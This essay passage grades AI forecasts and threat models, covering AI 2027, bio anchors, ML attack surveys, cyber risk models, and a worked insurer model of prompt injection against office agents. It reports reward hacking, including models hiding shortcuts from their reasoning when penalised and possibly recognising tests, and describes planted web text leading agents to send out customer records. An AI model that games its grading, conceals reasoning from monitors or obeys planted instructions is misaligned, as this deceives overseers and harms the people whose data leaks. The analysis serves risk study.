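Todd's scoring in October 2026 covers 18 months and more kinds of forecaster. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18. Most forecasters on one panel underestimated progress in programming. They thought that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at programming tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April.

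The largest error was in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

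Compared with errors this large, a scenario whose events unfold at three quarters of the depicted pace looks very good. Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, but he takes the figure of 70 to 90 percent from the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, so his verdict is only partly independent. His revenue comparison is independent, and on revenue the supposedly extreme scenario was too cautious.

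Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though predictions like these rarely get credit because there is no event to notice when they come true. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo also predicted no GDP growth from AI by 2026.

The pattern of errors has varied. In an earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, as most people did again in 2025. But the Metaculus forecasters had overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, whereas the more recent forecasts of revenue were much too low. Anyone who discounted forecasts of AI's commercial success because of the earlier record would have done badly.

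The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, gives a rough benchmark for a good hit rate. It makes about ten predictions each year and grades them the next. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Kokotajlo's essay gets 67 percent by the same rule, for claims that reached up to three years ahead instead of one. Both figures depend on how bold the claims were, because safe predictions, such as that next year's models will be better than this year's, raise the hit rate.

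### Why people remember these three

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's essay could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since 2021. People still read the essay in large part because it was accurate, so it is a biased sample of what scenario writers produce.

If 20 people write scenarios and each has a 10 percent chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Readers will later hear about that one. Kokotajlo wrote his essay for a workshop where other people also wrote vignettes. Nobody seems to have graded all of them, which would show whether his stands out because the method works, because he is good at it, or because someone was bound to be right.

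AI 2027 is a better test in this respect because it became famous within weeks, before anyone could know how accurate it would be, and people had already singled out its lead author for his earlier success. If the 2021 essay's success had been pure luck, AI 2027 should have done no better than other people's guesses. It did about as well as a survey of well-informed forecasters on benchmarks and clearly better on revenue, and it described the side effects of coding ability before most people had thought about them. That is moderately good evidence of skill, at least for forecasts one year ahead. *Situational Awareness* was also widely read from the start, so this bias doesn't affect its record much either.

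This track record is much weaker evidence about what comes next, because someone can be good at extending a trend without having special insight into what happens when it breaks. Kokotajlo told Collier that AI 2027 looks less far ahead than his first essay but spans more technological changes. Its later chapters require new kinds of AI design, models that learn continuously, and a period in which AI research is mostly automated.

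### Older futurists

The scale used for Kokotajlo's essay comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that scored the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. A grader gives each claim 0 to 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 means the claim was already generally known, and 5 means there was no trend to go by. Arb multiplies the two scores and calls the result "smartness", so an easy prediction scores low even when it comes true.

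| | Average correctness (0 to 2) | Average smartness (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 0.82 | 2.50 |
| Kokotajlo, 2022 to 2024 | 1.43 | 3.37 |

Kokotajlo's average for correctness doesn't quite match his yearly results either. Nineteen correct and nine partly correct claims make 47 points, and 47 ÷ 35 is 1.34. He still scores well above Asimov, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and different people graded the two. Every Kokotajlo claim that the grader marked completely wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, meaning it went beyond what experts already agreed on.

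Dan Luu, a programmer who has also graded several futurists, criticized Arb's scoring as too generous. Old predictions are often vague, and a grader who knows what happened can usually find a reading that fits. The difficulty score doesn't solve this, because the grader also has to guess how surprising a claim would have seemed decades ago, and a generous reading can raise a claim's scores for both correctness and difficulty.

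Predictions are easier to check when they come as a specific list. In 1967 Herman Kahn, one of the founders of scenario planning, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, compared with about 80 percent of those in computing and communications. Computing had a long, steady trend to extend, unlike most of the other fields.

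The AI scenarios also did well where they extended measured trends. Kokotajlo told Collier that he got his figures for model size by extending trends that another researcher, Ajeya Cotra, had studied. Aschenbrenner's best forecasts extended a straight-line trend in computing power. The scenarios failed on Chinese industrial policy and on what makes Americans leave a social network, for which no comparable trend data exist.

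### Hits and misses by kind of detail

The table below sorts the clearest cases. It draws on three scenarios by six people, and Kokotajlo was the lead author of two of them. Several entries depend on the same assumption, that AI would keep improving quickly, so they are not independent successes. The last row is almost empty because most of the harm in these scenarios comes after 2026, so the kind of detail that matters most to a threat model is nearly untested.

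| Kind of detail | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Models reason in text before answering; training on code also produces hacking skill | Agents learn their skills from games |
| Order of events | Chatbots, then written reasoning, then agents | The Pentagon starts hiring AI companies only after China begins to nationalize its AI research |
| Date | AI assistants come into wide use by 2026 | Chip controls, two years too late; a $500 billion company, four months too early |
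| Size | Computing power for the largest training run of 2024; OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | Programming scores, too high; chatbot users and 2026 revenue, too low |
| Actor | A few American companies lead, with Chinese ones months behind | One American company has a clear lead |
| Access | A company withholds a model that is good at hacking | Free models fade; leading companies can keep out top criminal groups by mid-2026 |
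| Institutional response | Washington restricts chip sales to China; the Pentagon hires AI companies | China nationalizes AI research in 2026; political groups build separate internets |
| Harm | No clear case yet | AI propaganda transforms politics by 2026 |

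## How well formal models have matched reality

Readers can check a scenario's claims about events once the date has passed. Many threat models make no predictions, so testing one means finding out whether the attackers it assumes exist and whether real systems give them the access it describes. Risk models and forecasting models produce numbers, and a few of these are now old enough to compare with events.

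### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues tested assumptions about attackers' access to AI systems. Between April and July 2023, they asked people who build these systems at companies what an outsider could see or change. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 271 people answered at least some of them. The researchers then compared the answers with the six attacks that academics study most.

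| Attack | What the attacker does | Systems that gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model performs badly | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a pattern in the training data that later triggers a chosen output | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | 4.1% if the attacker must see inside the model, 34.6% if not |
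| Model stealing | Copies a model by sending it inputs and recording the outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out properties of the training data from the model's weights | 4.8% |

All six attacks are therefore possible against at least some companies, though the survey doesn't show whether any of those companies had been attacked. The table also shows that the least realistic academic assumption is that attackers can get the model itself. Only 7.7 percent of respondents said that anyone could get hold of it, while about half let outsiders see its outputs. An attack that needs the model's weights works against far fewer companies than one that needs only its outputs.

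Academics also tend to assume an unusual number of queries, the inputs an attacker sends to the model. Grosse and colleagues compared their respondents' query limits with the fewest queries that published attacks had needed.

| Queries | Evasion attacks needing this many | Model-stealing attacks needing this many | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
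| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |

Companies mostly allow either a few queries or an unlimited number, while most of the evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000. These attacks also work on systems with no limit. The bottom four rows of the table add up to 29 percent of the systems, which is the most such attacks could reach, so the research is closer to practice than it first appears from the table. Attacks that needed fewer than 100 queries could reach up to 44 percent.

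There is a similar mismatch for poisoning. Of 16 published attacks, 13 altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data and the other three altered more. About half of the respondents took less than 10 percent of their training data, or none, from public sources. Most respondents (72 percent) said that nobody outside the company could reach their data, yet fewer than half of the companies in that group avoided public sources completely. An attacker can corrupt public material before a company collects it, much as the fraudster in the Hadley story posts a review without logging in to anything.

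The survey covers only the access that respondents knew about, and an attacker may find more. Respondents worked mainly in Europe and North America. The survey also excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it leaves out firms like Hadley that rent a finished agent and connect it to a mailbox. Those firms have probably become much more common since 2023.

### Attackers who guess

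Attackers with the right access may still not use it as academics expect. A typical research attack on an image classifier begins with the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. The simplest version is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the model's error on the correct answer. Each pixel moves by ε in whichever direction makes the error larger. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate this, or a similar model to practice on.

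Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that people who attack real systems use much simpler tactics. Microsoft's red team later found the same. The researchers found no case involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They also got data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In the few others that the researchers examined, the attackers had used decades-old tricks.

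This evidence is too weak to establish the claim in the paper's title. If an attacker used gradients successfully, the detector would confidently classify the phishing page as safe, so the page wouldn't be among the 9,000 that the detector was unsure about. Similarly, the incident database contains only failures that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues admit on one of the last slides of their conference talk that they can't yet prove their claim.

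A better argument concerns the defenses attackers face. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, which combine machine learning with ordinary rules and return results after a delay. The first layers block anyone who makes many attempts. Spammers can't easily tell which layer caught a message, so a method that beats one model in a laboratory may not work against the whole system.

Attackers also care about costs that researchers seldom count. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the value of the attacker's time. Most attack papers measured cost in queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, but the third-placed team was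 the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. A criminal who pays staff by the hour might therefore prefer the third-placed team's approach.

Later work has mostly accepted the point. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) studies software that watches a network for intruders. Outsiders can't see inside such software and have no obvious way to query it. They also can't freely change one of the measurements it uses, because the measurements depend on one another. The most practical attack is to change the traffic without any knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a detector in real use, but acknowledges that criminals might instead make random changes and keep whichever work best. It assumes the two kinds of attack would otherwise be alike. If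 so, using gradients is mainly a faster way for testers to find weaknesses that a patient criminal could also find.

### Assuming the worst on purpose

Academics have a good reason to assume an unrealistically strong attacker. A defense that holds against someone who knows everything about the model should also hold against someone who knows less. A defense tested only against today's criminals may fail as soon as they improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) shows how easily weak tests mislead. It examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine learning conference and broke seven. Many had made the model's gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors it would have helped the attacker find. These defenses looked strong because the standard attack failed, but they did not hold up against attacks designed specifically for them.

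That is a convincing argument for testing against a powerful attacker, and the survey doesn't refute it. An attacker's access can also change quickly. Almost half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents adapted someone else's model, and an attacker can practice on the original if anyone can download it.

This argument doesn't settle which defenses a company should buy, however. Strong defenses cost money and can slow a system down, and *A No-Defense Defense* argues that they add little in network monitoring. Apruzzese and colleagues think defenses that stop only poorly informed attackers are worth having, because most attackers are poorly informed. Someone in Colin Wray's position would do well to restrict access to the customer database before paying for protection against gradient-based attacks.

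### Faster attacks with old methods

To price a policy, an insurer needs to know how many attacks to expect and how much they will cost, not just the worst case. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues tried to estimate both with models of cybercrime. They expected AI to raise annual losses in seven of their nine scenarios.

Eleven months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It said AI had made attackers faster and more persistent, increased the scale of their attacks and cut their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used security-testing software with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Some attacks knocked services offline,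 and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

This matches the direction the models predicted and supports one of their design choices. Murray and colleagues described every attack with a catalog of actions that human hackers already take. That would have been a serious mistake if AI had mainly introduced new actions, which it hasn't done so far.

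The models may have been wrong about where the increase comes from. In their estimates, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The NCSC's emphasis on speed and persistence, and Faisal's description of automated attempts "in quick succession", suggest that each attacker is now trying much more often. But these accounts describe the rise only in words, so they can't show whether each criminal is making more attempts or there are more criminals.

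Murray and colleagues also assumed that defenders wouldn't respond, but defenders have. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, published on November 3, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. These fixes prevent some losses but may make others happen sooner, because criminals can study an update to find flaws in machines that haven't installed it.

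None of this checks a dollar estimate against recorded losses. A count of thefts wouldn't be enough to do that, because the check also requires an estimate of what losses would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. For example, if losses from one kind of fraud rise from £100 million to £200 million in a year, but would have reached £120 million without AI, then AI multiplied them by 1.67, not 2. Murray and colleagues also call their figures illustrations, so grading them as forecasts would be a little unfair.

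The NCSC's predictions are easier to check but mostly vague. On November 3 Horne warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws discovered. Three weeks later the agency said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September, so part of what Horne predicted may already have been under way. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls it "highly likely" that AI will increase attackers' speed and scale, and unlikely that it will fundamentally change their goals. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) will provide a more useful test because it has a deadline. It warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, though "AI-powered" should be defined before November 2028.

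### Systems that game their grading

Theories about misaligned AI have a longer record, at least for one mechanism. Developers can't train a system directly on what they want, so they train it on something they can measure, such as a human rating or a passed test. If the system finds a way to score well without doing the job, training reinforces that too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described this problem with examples such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The same year, OpenAI reported that an AI playing a boat-racing game had learned to circle a lagoon and repeatedly hit the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.

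A small calculation shows when this should happen. Suppose a programming model earns a point if its code passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes with probability p. Tampering with the tests always works unless a checker notices, which happens with probability c and earns nothing. Training favors tampering whenever

1 − c > p.

If honest attempts pass 60 percent of the time, the checker has to catch more than 40 percent of tampering for honest attempts to pass more often than tampering does. A better model will succeed honestly more often, which reduces the incentive to tamper, but it may also get better at fooling the checker. The theory gives this condition but doesn't predict which change will be faster.

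AI 2027 included the same mechanism in its account of late 2025. In the passage that AI Futures Project later graded, researchers set up demonstrations in which a model tries to get a better rating by hiding evidence that it failed a task.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. OpenAI researchers had produced a similar effect on purpose in 2025, when they penalized a model for writing about cheating and it learned to cheat without writing about it. In both cases the penalty applied to what the model wrote, so the model could easily avoid it by writing less. Google cites the episode as a reason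 not to penalize a model's reasoning.

Google found that Gemini 4 Argon had in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. The model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit that behavior.

Amodei and colleagues correctly described the mechanism of reward hacking years before anyone trained a language model to reason in text, and it has since appeared in systems that have little in common with a boat-racing program. They didn't say when it would become common in commercial models or how often it would happen, and risk modelers still need a more precise rate than "rare". How much harm it does is also unclear. A model that cheats on a programming exercise wastes its developer's time, but one that cheats when checking other models for safety could hide something dangerous.

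These reports also provide only part of the evidence Carlsmith's argument requires. His third premise concerns systems that seek power in unintended ways, and a model can cheat on a test without seeking power. Gemini's good behavior in the monitoring tests is mild evidence that cheating doesn't quickly lead to power-seeking. The evidence is only mild because a model may recognize that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes appeared to in the blackmail study.

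### Cotra's biological anchors

Unlike the theory of gamed rewards, which gives no dates, other formal work is mostly about dates. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report on when developers would be able to afford enough computing power to train an AI that could transform the economy. Scott Alexander reexamined its parts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988, based on the computing power of the human brain, that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar calculations around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's much more careful version estimated the computing needed to train a brain-like system, not just to run one, and allowed for better algorithms. Her median was about 2050, which now looks at least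 as inaccurate as Moravec's 2040 prediction.

Her model has two halves. One is the amount of computing that training would need. Cotra took several guesses from biology, the "anchors", and averaged them. Some started from the human brain, and one from all the computation in the brains of every animal that ever lived, which turns out to be mostly worms. The other half is how quickly developers gain effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If growth is constant, the waiting time is

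years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(annual growth factor).

Cotra came close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast chips would get cheaper. Alexander considers this impressive, since it meant roughly predicting the boom in data centers. She left out the trend toward longer training runs, which made her somewhat too cautious. Her large error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI later estimated 3 times.

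Alexander says combined growth was 3.6 times a year in the old forecasts and 10.7 times a year in reality. The table shows how each correction changes the time needed for a trillionfold increase, which is roughly the increase he says the model had to cover.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| The original ones | 3.6 times | 22 |
| With only physical computing corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
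| With only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| With both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten excess years. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on this rate. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered that rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Later work found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the ways to reduce computing, and matching the 2012 program had become an easy task. Even without her adjustment, 1.7 would have been far too low.

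Alexander concludes that one bad estimate can ruin an otherwise good model, but other parts of this model may also have been wrong. A 2025 post, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, seems to be the recalculation he relies on. It updates a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. The new growth figures alone move that date only to late 2034. To reach about 2030, the post also cuts the computing needed for full automation from 10³⁶ calculations to 2 × 10³². It bases the cut on an estimate that the AI of 2024 could already do 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, a figure it describes as hard to support with data. So about half of the correction came from changing the computing requirement, the part of the model that involved biology.

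Some critics object to the whole method. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* compares it to rough estimates made by multiplying several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of between four and five. This fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, as the essay says of the worms, or if the errors all point the same way, as Alexander says Cotra's did. Alexander replies that the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones canceled out and left an answer close to the most sensible one. That is true of the average, but he concedes it could have been luck.

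Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report at the time, arguing that if the existing approach was going to take until 2050, researchers would find a new one well before then. Alexander thinks he was right about the date but, so far, wrong about the reason, since most of the progress came from scaling up the existing approach. The *Contra* essay disagrees, pointing out that since 2024 models have gained a great deal from using more computing on each answer, which Cotra's model didn't include.

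Cotra's range of likely dates was also too narrow. Her model put less than a 10 percent chance on dates as early as most forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety lab Apollo Research, attributed this to her using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. A simulation like SaferAI's, which draws each value from a range, would have produced a wider spread of dates and might have shown her which quantity to research further.

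### The wrong line on a graph

The model behind AI 2027's dates uses a different measure of progress, METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do the programming tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate. The model extends the trend in time horizons until AI becomes a "superhuman coder", better than the best human programmers.

AI Futures Project checked the model in February 2026 and found that the 80 percent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the model. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph that the group had originally shared, but the group had drawn that line incorrectly. The graph therefore made AI progress look well behind schedule when it was slightly ahead. Going by the incorrect line, an event that the scenario placed two years away would have been three years away.

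The figure of 1.04 is a limited success for the model. It shows that early data fit a 2027 arrival of the superhuman coder, but not that the model had forecast one, because the group ran the model many times with different inputs and took the central path only from runs in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The path also depends heavily on which model is used. For a world on AI 2027's schedule, the original model gives a time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the group's newer model gives about a year, some 17 times as long. A two-month horizon then would be far ahead of schedule under the original model and far behind under the newer one.

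Outsiders found other mistakes. A blogger called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and the group paid him $500 for pointing out bugs. The group wrote in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the main correction would have made the median arrival of the superhuman coder about nine months later. Critics could find these errors because the group had published its model. They could not have checked a story in the same way if it were based only on a writer's sense of what is plausible. But most readers of AI 2027 saw the graph and never looked at the code, and the model made the graph's incorrect line seem more precise to them.

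### Formal work by kind of detail

The table below sorts these results the same way as the scenario results. The entries come from very different kinds of work, and the attacker models were never meant as forecasts. Like the scenarios, formal models have done best on mechanisms and on quantities with long-running trends. They are least informative about how institutions respond, mostly because they omit this.

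| Kind of detail | Right | Wrong or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Systems game the measure that trains them; AI speeds up existing kinds of cyberattack | Little sign that real attackers calculate gradients |
| Order of events | AI masters tasks that take people seconds before tasks that take hours | Whether small failures of control will come before large ones |
| Date | Time horizons in early 2026 fit a path to a superhuman coder in 2027 | Cotra's median of about 2050, probably decades too late |
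| Size | Growth in AI spending; the falling price of computing | Algorithmic progress, far too low; how often models game their grading |
| Actor | Cybercriminals keep using familiar methods | The expert attacker of many academic papers is rare |
| Access | Outsiders can query about four in ten systems | Attackers seldom have the weights or a large share of the training data |
| Institutional response | No clear case yet | Cybercrime models leave out defenders, who are fixing flaws much faster |
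| Harm | AI-assisted attacks are increasing | Estimates of losses in dollars; any harm from misaligned AI on the scale Carlsmith describes |

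## Turning a story into a model that can be checked

The argument for combining formal models with scenarios is that scenarios can add the institutional responses that models often leave out, while models can add the probabilities that scenarios often lack. The story of Ruth Pell is short enough to test this argument in full, by converting the story into a model and then writing a new story from the result. All the numbers about office agents below are invented.

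Suppose Hadley's insurer also covers 2,000 other small firms whose office agents can open customer records. It wants to know how many dollars it will lose in 2027 to fraudsters who plant instructions on web pages.

### From story to calculation

The insurer's modeler lists the story's claims, labels each by kind of detail, and asks whether changing it would change the expected loss.

| Claim in the story | Kind of detail | Decision |
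|---|---|---|
| Hadley is outside Leeds, and Ruth has a call at eleven | None | Drop |
| The theft happens on March 9, 2027 | Date | Keep the year |
| A fraudster poses as a chef | Actor | Keep the fraudster, drop the chef |
| Wray gives the agents broad access before the review appears | Access, order of events | Keep as a condition |
| The agent obeys text on a web page | Mechanism | Keep as a step |
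| The agent sends 4,200 records | Size | Keep, as part of the loss per theft |
| The agent gives Ruth a fair summary | Mechanism | Drop, because the records have already gone |
| A customer gets a false invoice | Harm | Keep as a step |
| Wray cuts off the agents nine days later | Institutional response | Drop, for the same reason |

The insurer is counting only firms that have already made the same decision about access as Wray, so that decision is a condition rather than a step. Three steps remain: an agent reads the planted text, it sends out the records, and a customer pays a false invoice. Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened.

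SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends leaving out any step that the outcome doesn't require, and not splitting a step when there are data on its result but not on how that result comes about. In the story, the agent exports the records and then emails them. The model treats this as one step because a tester can see whether records leave the company.

The firms have the same office agents in both columns because the insurer wants to know what changes when fraudsters start using AI to write the planted text. A baseline without any AI would have no agents to attack, so its loss would be zero.

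| | Fraudsters write the text | AI writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pages per year | 200 | 400 |
| An agent reads the page | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The agent sends out the records | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A customer pays | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Successful thefts per year | 6 | 18 |
| Loss per theft | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss per year | $300,000 | $900,000 |

The extra pages alone would raise the loss to $600,000, and the more persuasive text alone would raise it to $450,000.

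### Which estimate matters most

Because the model multiplies its inputs, a 10 percent error in any one of them changes the loss by 10 percent. The estimate that matters most is therefore the one that could be off by the largest percentage. To find it, the modeler gives each input a low and a high value, then changes one input at a time while keeping the others at their values in the right-hand column.

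| Input | Low to high | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pages | 100 to 1,600 | $225,000 to $3.6 million |
| An agent reads the page | 0.2 to 0.4 | $600,000 to $1.2 million |
| The agent sends out the records | 0.1 to 0.6 | $300,000 to $1.8 million |
| A customer pays | 0.3 to 0.6 | $540,000 to $1.08 million |
| Loss per theft | $30,000 to $80,000 | $540,000 to $1.44 million |

The number of planted pages matters most, and it is missing from the original story. The insurer could correct the estimate by paying a security firm to scan review sites. No scan finds everything, so the firm could first post 50 harmless test pages, with the sites' permission. If the scan catches 40 of them, it finds about 80 percent of such pages. If it then finds 240 real ones in a year, the true number is probably around 300, and the expected loss falls to $675,000.

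The chance that the agent sends out the records is the next most important estimate, and it is easier to check. A tester can set up an agent with a fake customer database, show it planted text and count how often records leave. If AI raises the rate from 20 to 30 percent, as claimed, random variation could easily hide the difference in 100 runs for each kind of text, but 400 of each would usually reveal it.

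### Missing paths, signals and a date

The story covers only one method of attack. Fraudsters can also email their instructions to a firm or, as in the SalesBleed attack, type them into a sales form. Suppose they send 100 such messages a year, agents read 90 percent of them and send out records in 10 percent of those cases, and a customer then pays half the time. That adds 4.5 thefts. The modeler might add another three for methods nobody has thought of, bringing the total to 25.5 thefts and the loss to about $1.28 million.

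Modelers call this allowance a leak term, and it is much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. SaferAI acknowledges that the leak term is important but sets it to zero in its cyber models for simplicity.

The insurer then decides to track the quarterly scan of review sites, the monthly agent test, and its customers' claims. It will score the 2027 forecast on March 31, 2028, which allows time for late claims. It also decides in advance what would count as a miss. If thefts happen independently, an average of six a year would produce 12 or more in only about 2 percent of years, and an average of 18 would produce 11 or fewer in about 5 percent. So 12 or more thefts through planted pages would favor the higher estimate, provided the insurer records how each theft began.

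The insurer should score its forecast for each step as well as for the total. Eighteen thefts could come from 400 pages and agents that send out records three times in ten, or from 1,200 pages and agents that do so once in ten. The insurer would have forecast the total correctly in both cases, but in the second it would have badly underestimated the number of fraudsters' pages and might spend its money on the wrong defense.

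SaferAI hopes to do something similar by registering predictions before other researchers run experiments that compare people working with and without AI. It expects these experiments to be a cleaner test than crime statistics. It also compares estimates from different methods, but acknowledges that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### From the model back to a story

In half of the cases where records leak, no customer pays, and the model counts the loss as zero. The following story starts with one of those cases.

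> On Monday, June 14, 2027, a landlord in Oldham rings Brill Flooring to ask why its bank details have changed. Maureen Tate, who does the accounts, says they haven't and tells him to ignore the invoice, which he does. She gets several more calls like it that week and gives the same answer. Her manager can see on the phone system how long each call takes, and these take two minutes if she doesn't ask questions. The contractor who set up the sales agent comes in on the first Thursday of the month. On July 1, while he is fixing the printer, she mentions the calls. By then seventeen customers have received false invoices and one has paid. He finds the agent's email, cuts off its access and goes home. Nobody writes to the website where the agent found the instructions, and the page stays up until October.

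The model has no one like Maureen, who is the first person at Brill to hear about the theft. She doesn't realize it is a theft, and the phone system gives her a reason not to find out. The model also has no delay between her first call and the contractor's visit. It fixes the chance that a customer pays at 0.5, but in the story that chance grows with every invoice the fraudster sends.

Suppose he sends one a day and each has a 4 percent chance of being paid. Over 17 days, the chance that at least one customer pays is 1 − 0.96¹⁷, or 50 percent, which matches the model. If Brill stopped him after three days by cutting off the agent and warning its customers, the chance would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 12 percent. If every insured firm did the same, the loss from planted pages would fall from $900,000 to about $207,000. A note by Maureen's phone reminding her to report any call about changed bank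 details might therefore reduce losses more than an expensive filter.

Dropping Wray's nine days from the first story was a mistake. The fair summary matters too, because it partly explains why nobody at Hadley noticed anything sooner.

The model allows at most one theft per page, but the page that stays up until October could lead to thefts from several firms. The model's total would then be too low. Thefts would also come in clusters, so the insurer would need a bigger gap than the one between 11 and 12 to tell the two estimates apart.

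The insurer can't learn from one story how many small firms rely on a contractor who visits once a month. But it can use the story to decide what to look up in its old claims, in this case the number of days between the first complaint and the warning to customers.

### A scenario and a model side by side

The AI Futures Project has been doing this on a larger scale since it began AI 2027. Its members didn't know what goals an advanced AI would have, so they wrote several hypotheses and put the one they found most likely into the story. Lifland told AXRP that their forecast of how quickly AI would improve after automating coding helped them space out the later milestones. The forecast of when AI would automate coding had less influence and mostly served to explain their reasoning.

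After publication, AI Futures Project used the story to make new forecasts. In February 2026, it calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The simple calculation left out a slowdown the group expected in the growth of computing power and research staff, so the group then used its numerical model, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo made his forecast for automated coding one month earlier than the model's, partly because of the scenario's record. This gave the story very little weight, but he could make the adjustment openly because he had a model's date to start from.

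In November, Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's evidence that AI was speeding up research by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 that month. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because matching the evidence no longer required such rapid growth. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but such a large speedup had been very unlikely under the model. The new dates therefore come from its few least likely runs, and the group couldn't say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

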